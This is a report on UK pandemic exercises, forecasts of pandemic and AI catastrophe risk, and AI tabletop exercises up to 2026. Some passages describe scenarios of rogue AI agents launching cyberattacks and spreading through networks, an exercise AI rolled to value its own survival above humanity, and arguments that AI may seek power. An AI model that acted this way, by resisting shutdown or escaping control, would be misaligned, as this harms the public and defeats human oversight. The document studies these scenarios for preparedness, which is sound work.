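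In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry therefore asks governments to publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will take each step. It also asks them to keep these documents in one online archive. Exercise Alice had met none of these standards.

### Exercise Pegasus

Britain tried out much of this thinking in Exercise Pegasus, which the health department (DHSC) led in autumn 2025. UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a ministerial statement, describes three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October. They covered, in turn, the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage after containment failed. The first two days covered the early period that Cygnus and Crimson Contagion had skipped.

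The virus was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Epidemiologists, behavioural scientists and others designed the scenario and kept most of it secret so that the players would react as they might in a real crisis, according to the UK government's July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums.

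A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals. Hansard (2026) also records 16 focus groups and four surveys, in which 2,000 members of the public took part. They were a response to Cygnus, in which officials had no evidence of how the public would react.

In the same debate Baroness Finn, a Conservative, objected that Pegasus took place on days with breaks in between, whereas a real pandemic is "relentless, cumulative and exhausting". The minister replied that the organisers had made it as realistic as they could, and that exercises were partly meant to help people get to know one another before an emergency. Finn's objection is a good one, because the length of an emergency was among the things that exercises before 2020 handled worst. But no government could take thousands of officials off their jobs for months. Three days spread over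 six weeks was a reasonable compromise, as long as nobody treats the result as a test of endurance.

Pegasus also fell short of the exercise that Hallett had recommended. The Scottish Government quotes her as saying that such an exercise should include "multiple waves over a number of years", but the published outline of Pegasus has only one progression, from emergence to mitigation. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026.

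In July 2026 the government was still promising to publish its full report in winter 2026, and the Welsh Government expects both its own report and the British one at the end of the year. Publication in winter would miss the Inquiry's three-month deadline, which fell at the end of January 2026 if counted from the last of the three main days, or in the autumn if counted from a recovery phase in the summer. It would still be much quicker than for Cygnus, whose report took four years to come out.

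### What the 2026 strategy took from Pegasus

The government used early findings from Pegasus in DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which it published in March to replace the 2011 influenza strategy. Most of these findings resemble points that players or evaluators had raised before.

| Subject raised by Pegasus | Promise in the strategy | Earlier exercise with a similar finding |
|---|---|---|
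| Unclear roles in making decisions, and poor guidance for local bodies | New guidance on who is responsible for what | Cygnus, 2016 |
| Which workers get scarce protective equipment | A model for setting priorities across government | Crimson Contagion, 2019 (disputes over scarce supplies) |
| Which workers count as critical | A revised list | Crimson Contagion, 2019 |
| Emergency powers | A draft law for any kind of pandemic by March 2027 | Cygnus, 2016 |
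| The effects of measures such as isolation | Reviews of the evidence for each main route of infection | Alice, 2016 |

The confusion over roles is the most discouraging entry, because officials had known about it for nine years. Local forums raised a related problem again shortly before Pegasus, in a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that feedback from 17 forums cited inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. The strategy doesn't resolve the confusion, because DHSC says it is not a response plan and leaves operational roles to other documents. One of these is an internal description, dating from 2025, of how central government would run a pandemic response. Officials are now revising it in light of Pegasus.

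In other respects the strategy differs clearly from earlier policy. It aims to contain early cases, which the 2011 document had all but ruled out for influenza, and promises testing that laboratories can expand to the whole population if necessary. It asks planners to prepare for five routes of infection: through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The targets for stocks of protective equipment now allow for people who spread a disease without symptoms. COVID-19 and the Inquiry probably contributed more to these changes than Pegasus did, since ministers had committed to a new strategy before the exercise.

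The main worst-case figure has hardly changed. The strategy cites a respiratory pandemic in which, without countermeasures, half the population falls ill and 840,000 people die, compared with 820,000 deaths in the influenza scenario of 2019. In a population of about 69 million, about 2.4% of those who fall ill would die, almost exactly the rate planners assumed in 2011. The figure matters less now because officials also have to plan for several kinds of disease and for stopping them. But an official who sees only this figure could still conclude that the job is to cope with mass death rather than prevent it.

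At least one tool went from the exercise into real use. During Pegasus, officials checked a system called the Biothreats Radar, which combines government data and public information on outbreaks, and they then used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The UK government reports this as an achievement but gives no evidence that the tool made the response faster or better. South Korea's diagnostic method is a similar case, with the same gap in the evidence.

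Whether the other lessons last will depend partly on money. The strategy has about £1 billion in funding for the current spending period. But Lord Scriven, a vice-president of the Local Government Association, told the Lords that local forums were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) called the country "underprepared" and criticised plans that deal with one emergency at a time. A single-disease exercise like Pegasus doesn't test what would happen if a second crisis took staff away, as preparations for a no-deal Brexit had.

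## Probability forecasts of pandemics and of AI, 2017 to 2026

Exercises like Clade X and Event 201 showed players what a pandemic might do, but not how likely one was. We need numerical forecasts to check whether experts judged the danger correctly. Economists and insurers had published yearly probabilities of a pandemic before COVID-19 appeared, and forecasters have since estimated the probability of catastrophes caused by AI.

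### The yearly chance of a pandemic

The simplest method is to count past pandemics. The White House Council of Economic Advisers did this in *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* (2019), published three months before the first reports from Wuhan. The Council counted four influenza pandemics in 100 years, so it put the chance of another at 4% a year. It estimated that another pandemic would cost the United States between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion and, in the worst case, kill more than half a million Americans.

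A probability lets people compare a danger with the price of guarding against it. The Council valued a vaccine that was ready at the start of an average pandemic at $730 billion. Multiplying this by the 4% annual probability gives an expected benefit of $29 billion a year, or about $90 per American, more than four times the price of an ordinary dose. Few people seem to have noticed the Council's report. Timothy Taylor, an economist who regularly reads government reports, admitted in Conversable Economist's *Mulling Pandemic Advice from September 2019* (2021) that he had skipped it.

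Four pandemics are a small sample. If pandemics arrive at random and at a steady rate, four in a century is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 10% a year. The count also depends on the period and the definition. British officials got 3% from the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, while the Council's 100-year period was just long enough to include 1918. *Global health 2050*, a report by a *Lancet* commission, counts at least four more after 1918, for a total of at least five. All these counts include mild pandemics like the one in 2009 but exclude coronaviruses.

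Insurers use catastrophe models to simulate earthquakes and floods that are too rare to estimate from past records, and some have done the same for disease. In *Pandemic risk* (2017), Fan, Jamison and Summers cited an insurance model's estimate of a 0.5 to 1% chance in any year of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918. They calculated that pandemic influenza would kill an average of 720,000 people a year, mostly in rare and extreme events. In their historical data, six pandemics had each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's people, and the 1918 pandemic had killed at least 1%. COVID-19 fell between these, killing about 0.2% in its first two years by the WHO's estimate.

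In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues studied four centuries of epidemics and estimated the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at about 2% a year. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and counted how many contained such a pandemic. Their 2023 paper for the Center for Global Development, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, put the chance at 2 to 3%.

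At 2.5% a year, the chance of going ten years without such a pandemic is 0.975^10, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one is 47%. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same and that each year is independent of the others.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| German planners, 2012 | Modi-SARS | 0.1 to 1% | 1 to 10% |
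| Insurance model cited by Fan and colleagues | Influenza on the scale of 1918 | 0.5 to 1% | 5 to 10% |
| British health officials | Influenza pandemic of any severity | 3% | 26% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Influenza pandemic of any severity | 4% | 34% |
| Marani and colleagues | Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | About 2% | About 18% |
| Madhav and colleagues | Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | 2 to 3% | 18 to 26% |

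The last estimate depends heavily on how many people COVID-19 killed. Madhav and colleagues mention 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022, but in their model a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people has a 4.2% chance each year, and a 2 to 3% chance corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. They therefore presumably allowed for deaths that countries did not report. Their confidence intervals cover only random variation in the simulation, not the possibility that the model is wrong. Outsiders can't easily check the model because much of the code is proprietary. It also leaves out terrorism and laboratory accidents, so it gives no probability for the attacks in Dark Winter and Clade X.

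COVID-19 can't settle which of these estimates is best. A pandemic of that size is three times as likely in any given year at a true annual rate of 3% as at 1%, so its arrival favours the higher figure by only a factor of three. The researchers who wrote after 2020 also already knew that it had happened.

### Forecasts in early 2020

In February 2020 forecasters faced the narrower question of how far one outbreak would spread. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified some of the best of them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces Tetlock's work to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War. His later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on questions about the next year or so.

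On 20 February 2020 the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases worldwide a month later. The WHO had counted about 76,000 by then, nearly all of them in China, where the outbreak was slowing. By 20 March it had counted about 234,000.

One miss does not prove poor calibration, since an event with a 3% chance should happen about once in 33 times. But the Brier score, the usual scoring rule, penalizes a confident miss heavily. On a yes-or-no question, it squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 3% scores 0.94, while one who said 50% scores 0.25.

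A larger set of forecasts from April 2020 gives better evidence. Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts to predict four outcomes of the pandemic by the end of the year. For each, the experts gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If they had been well calibrated, about three of the four ranges would have contained it. On average, only 1.8 did, mostly because the experts expected too small a pandemic, and members of the public did worse.

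Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that journalists and officials went wrong mainly by treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason to do nothing, rather than by forecasting badly. He thought the pandemic was hard to predict in mid-February, and noted that the stock market had missed it too. But he argued that even a 10 or 20% chance of catastrophe would have justified quarantine and distancing, without waiting for proof. He praised the journalist Kelsey Piper for giving good advice even though her prediction was wrong. She wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still possible, and later urged readers to buy essential supplies.

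The IMF's later estimate of lost output, $13.8 trillion, supports his argument. A 10% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $1.38 trillion, not counting deaths. The forecaster Liptay made a similar point to UnHerd, saying that a government should prepare for the "95% outcome" in the hope of avoiding it.

But Alexander does not show that anyone at the time put the chance at 10 or 20%. The only dated forecast he gives is the superforecasters' 3%, which concerned a number of cases, not a global disaster. A low probability also justifies some measures more easily than others. Ordering masks and preparing tests in January would have done little harm if the outbreak had died out, whereas closing every school would have done a lot.

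His argument also has trouble with false alarms. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, another writer he praises, cited a CDC projection to warn of a million Ebola cases within months, but there were about 30,000. Slate Star Codex does not count this as a failed prediction, because Tufekci meant only that it might happen. That is fair for a single warning, but someone who says "it might happen" about every outbreak can never be wrong. If the same person gave each outbreak a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, we could check whether about one in ten did.

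### Why detailed stories seem likely

People ignored a modest probability in February 2020, but a vivid scenario can also make an unlikely event seem more likely. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. An invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and the break, and 0.14% for the break alone.

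Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the story easier to believe, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. The wording of the question also matters. In another of their experiments, far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many men out of 100 fitted a description than when asked what percentage did.

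Suppose a pandemic scenario has five steps: an animal virus infects people, spreads easily among them, escapes containment, circulates for a year without a vaccine and overwhelms hospitals in most countries. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or 33%. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11%.

Tetlock found that scenarios could mislead experts about their own subjects. In experiments from his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists on Canada and Japan worked through detailed stories about how those countries might change, including the possible secession of Quebec. Each story seemed plausible on its own, so the specialists raised its probability without lowering the others enough. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to well over 100%. The exercise most distorted the estimates of the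 open-minded experts, who had usually been the better forecasters, because they found more of the stories believable.

People may arrive at a pandemic exercise with far too low an estimate of the probability of a pandemic, so even if the exercise raises it, they will not necessarily leave with one that is too high. The Council of Economic Advisers thought that people underestimated severe pandemics because they are rare. Organisers could check how estimates change by asking each player for a probability at the start and end of the day.

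Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an estimate too low, because a catastrophe may come about in several ways and the product covers only one. People also tend to forget that the early steps, if they happen, may make the later ones more likely. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock helped to found, reproduces part of an argument about AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI systems capable of advanced planning by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would then have strong incentives to use them. He gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in ways that caused enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth. The product is about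 14%. Adding ten percentage points to each step, which few people could confidently argue against, raises it to 25%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the probabilities of disasters as far ahead as 2100. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, many of them on AI, nuclear weapons or disease. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. The 150 million deaths in Clade X, about 2% of the world's people, would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

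The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures come from Hadshar, and the experts for those figures are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
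| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. They put the chance of one caused by disease at 1.8%, split fairly evenly between natural and engineered pathogens. They gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the AI experts gave it 0.35%.

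These answers cannot be scored until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly because feedback comes so slowly. The organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% instead of 12%, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's views, perhaps because many of them already knew each other, and this skill is poor evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

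The participants exchanged arguments for four months, with prizes for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people were more inclined to look for evidence that confirmed their views when they were less likely to face an embarrassing correction. The people most worried about AI gave unusually high estimates for the distant future, but their short-range forecasts were not extreme. The choice of participants may also have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

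Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how people are asked to express them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they had to answer with odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered with a percentage. Superforecasters and experts are probably less sensitive to the wording, but no one had tested them. The difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.1% may therefore not mean much.

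### The first answers, in 2025

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
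|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That explains some of the surprise, though forecasters are supposed to allow for unexpected developments. The four results also aren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

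Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, although the experts did much better on those in this table. The experts also expected faster progress in other technologies, which made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The typical individual in either group did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than one person's forecasts.

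The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risk from AI or any other source. This is weak evidence either way, because the participants differed little in accuracy and only a few questions concerned AI. Someone worried about AI could argue that only the AI questions matter and that the experts did better on those, but predicting that a model will pass a mathematics test is different from predicting that it will kill people.

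A follow-up survey helps to separate these two issues. The superforecasters who replied had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the experts at 2%. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the two groups raised their estimates to 1% and 6%. Faster progress should therefore make superforecasters more worried, by their own reasoning. But even if both groups agreed about the speed of AI, the experts' estimate would still be six times as high.

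### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

More recent forecasts, made after ChatGPT's release, still mostly underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Many came from a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and included his own mistakes in the comparison.

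| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | A rate of $100 billion by July 2026 |

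The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the seven. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

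According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. This record weakens the case for discounting their predictions because they have something to sell. The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated the speed of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the actual pace at about 75% of the scenario's.

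Todd's conclusion is a little too broad. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and some also predicted AI test scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey from around the start of 2025. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of computer use and by 20 on one of computer security. The errors were mostly underestimates, but their size depended on whom the survey asked and how far ahead they had to forecast.

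### Attaching questions to scenarios

A score on a mathematics test is weak evidence of which AI scenario, if any, we are heading towards. In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that planners write several scenarios of the distant future and attach a cluster of short-term questions to each. Forecasters would give probabilities for the possible answers, and as the actual answers came in, planners could see which scenario was becoming more likely.

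For a pandemic scenario like Event 201, someone could have asked in January 2020 whether three countries outside China would report sustained local spread by the end of February. A good question has different answers in different scenarios. If deaths would pass 1,000 both in an outbreak that ends by summer and in one that lasts three years, planners can't use a question about 1,000 deaths to tell which one they face.

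The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people to find such questions for AI. Some put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and others put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030, so both could watch the same events until then and keep most of their original opinion.

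Forecasts have become much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which used to take a team of superforecasters weeks and thousands of dollars to answer. Planners could therefore afford to attach hundreds of questions to every scenario. They would also want conditional forecasts, such as how much more likely a vaccine shortage becomes if the first outbreak is in a country that makes vaccines. Alexander says nobody yet knows whether AI can make conditional forecasts well.

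## AI exercises and written AI scenarios, 2020 to 2026

Since about 2020, people who worry about advanced AI have used the same two methods as pandemic planners. Some run tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, AI companies or the AI itself. Others write stories about the next few years, with dates and numbers. The best-known story, *AI 2027*, begins in 2025, so readers can compare its first two years with what happened.

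Most of these exercises and stories concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition, and the players in one exercise found that their advice depended on which definition they used.

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop more powerful AI. Each turn, they set policy and choose which research to fund. A technology tree, a chart showing which advances make others possible, limits what they can attempt. Facilitators use dice and their own judgement to decide how each attempt turns out.

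By 2024 the facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years, and some patterns recurred. Teams raced one another, which made the fictional world less stable. Governments and companies from the same country wanted different things. Players negotiated international agreements that later came under strain. Poor computer security or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Good endings nearly always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

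The game was run 43 times, far more often than Clade X or Event 201. Repetition helps because one group of players may behave oddly, but 43 groups are unlikely to be odd in the same way. But it can't correct for the effects of the rules, which all the groups shared. If a game rewards the team that reaches powerful AI first, most teams will race. The finding that agreements were hard to keep is more informative than the finding that teams raced, because players proposed and broke the agreements themselves.

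### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs the largest series of AI exercises. Its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average group had 13 or 14 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

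In the usual format, the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis, learn that it has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. The players don't have to prepare, so the exercise is easy to repeat with different people.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. A cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories.

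The players could not agree on a response until they knew who had attacked. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China from acting against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, players looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

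They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do so. They had no list of the most vulnerable systems, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors when trying to decide which infrastructure to unplug first. The AI did not communicate in the second turn, so they asked for an analysis of its motives, but nobody could provide one.

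The designers had withheld the attacker's identity and told players to discuss it, so the importance of attribution was partly built in. The conflict between the possible responses looks more like a discovery. The missing shutdown plan is specific enough to check, like HHS's finding about disaster law after Crimson Contagion. The results are weaker evidence of how a real National Security Council would behave than the setting suggests, because only 17 of the 50 players across the four runs were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior.

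In Two Moonshots, another scenario in the series, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which covers six runs, reports that players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who mainly feared the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The choice also depended on whether players thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. They had no quick way to check either country's technical claims.

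In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a worldwide pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of ten exercises with 119 participants. Participants disagreed about whether AI transforms the biological threat or only adds to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural virus.

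Open Philanthropy, which funded Clade X, is one of the donors to the RAND centre that runs the series. RAND says its donors don't influence its findings. The donors' money may help explain why there are so many exercises on this subject, but it doesn't explain what the players decided in them.

### A player in the role of the AI

The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, has a tabletop game in which one person plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and another represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on.

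A dice roll at the start determined the AI's values. Adler's AI was not malicious, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival above the good of humanity. The dice reflect the designers' view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. Another roll might have produced a harmless AI, so a disaster in one session is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is.

The organisers of Adler's session fixed the speed of AI progress to match *AI 2027*, so the game can show how people might respond to progress that fast, but not whether it will happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland report in *AI 2027* that the organisers had also used wargames when they wrote the scenario. A session that ends much as the scenario does is weak evidence for either, because each helped to shape the other.

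In one variant, the US government was unusually cautious and competent and led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In another, China had those qualities and the US government behaved more or less as people expect. The AIs won easily, and one player thought China had much less leverage than the United States. These were single sessions, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on what the designers assume about one government.

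The AI's role is the hardest to play well. Adler points out that a superintelligence would make better plans than a human player could. The game master also has to decide within moments whether an unusual plan works. The designer of a pandemic exercise can calculate how fast a virus would spread, but nobody can calculate what a much more intelligent opponent would do.

### Exercises by governments and AI companies

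The American government's first exercises dealt with much more ordinary problems. On 13 June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for four hours. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), they worked through a security incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed who should notify whom. CISA held a second exercise later that year that included foreign participants. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the lessons would go into an information-sharing playbook, which the agency published in January 2025. Exercise Alice had produced no comparable document on its hardest question, so CISA followed up better than Public Health England did, though CISA's problem was easier.

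Other governments started to include more serious possibilities. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with people from government, universities and business (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*). In Britain, the Government Office for Science produced five AI scenarios for testing policies (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, July 2026). Using five scenarios avoids at least one mistake from British pandemic planning, in which officials wrote a single worst case for each kind of risk.

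The most detailed findings come from exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe worked on with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional model called FlowGPT, which the players' government has funded and promoted. Criminals use it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download and run.

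Fifteen to twenty officials in each country played members of the cabinet. They spent a lot of time debating whether they were facing a national crisis or an ordinary policing problem, because no one had set a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on FlowGPT's developer to tell them how dangerous the model was. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. When the second model appeared, they lost even the influence they had over the first developer.

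The designers wrote the government's stake in FlowGPT into the scenario, so the conflict of interest was no surprise. It is still a useful addition because few of the pandemic exercises asked players to act against an organisation their own government had promoted, and the CDC's faulty test kits showed how much damage trust in one organisation can do. The players' request for independent testing of AI models is also specific enough to check later.

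In July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives also took part in a war game, in which they considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance. The countries had not announced a date (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*). The planned subject is AI-enabled attacks on banks, according to Sellers (2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*).

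*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately preparing for the political consequences of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Much of the work is educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

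Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which would mean by October 2027. This is close to a forecast, but it has no probability or definition of "major".

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, then an AI researcher with no great public profile, published "What 2026 Looks Like" online in August 2021. He wrote it one year at a time, asking what would probably come next if the previous year had gone as described. ChatGPT was still more than a year away. In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that the earlier story correctly anticipated the following:

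1. the rise of chatbots
2. chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering
3. the use of more computing power when a model answers, as well as when it is trained
4. sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips
5. training runs costing $100 million.

The list is impressive, particularly since the export controls depended on politicians as well as technical trends. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's story could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the year after he published the story, and he left in 2024.

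But Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his list of successes leaves out the misses. In the 2021 story, AI-driven propaganda and censorship are central, and the internet splits into separate ideological territories. AI propaganda is real, but it has not divided the internet in that way. Kokotajlo also expected AI to master the negotiation game Diplomacy around 2025, but a Meta system played it at a strong human level in 2022.

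People wrote many stories about AI in 2021, and readers remember Kokotajlo's because its predictions did well. Like Event 201's choice of a coronavirus, its accuracy is less impressive when all the other attempts are counted. The story's record is still a reason to take his next scenario seriously.

### The story told in *AI 2027*

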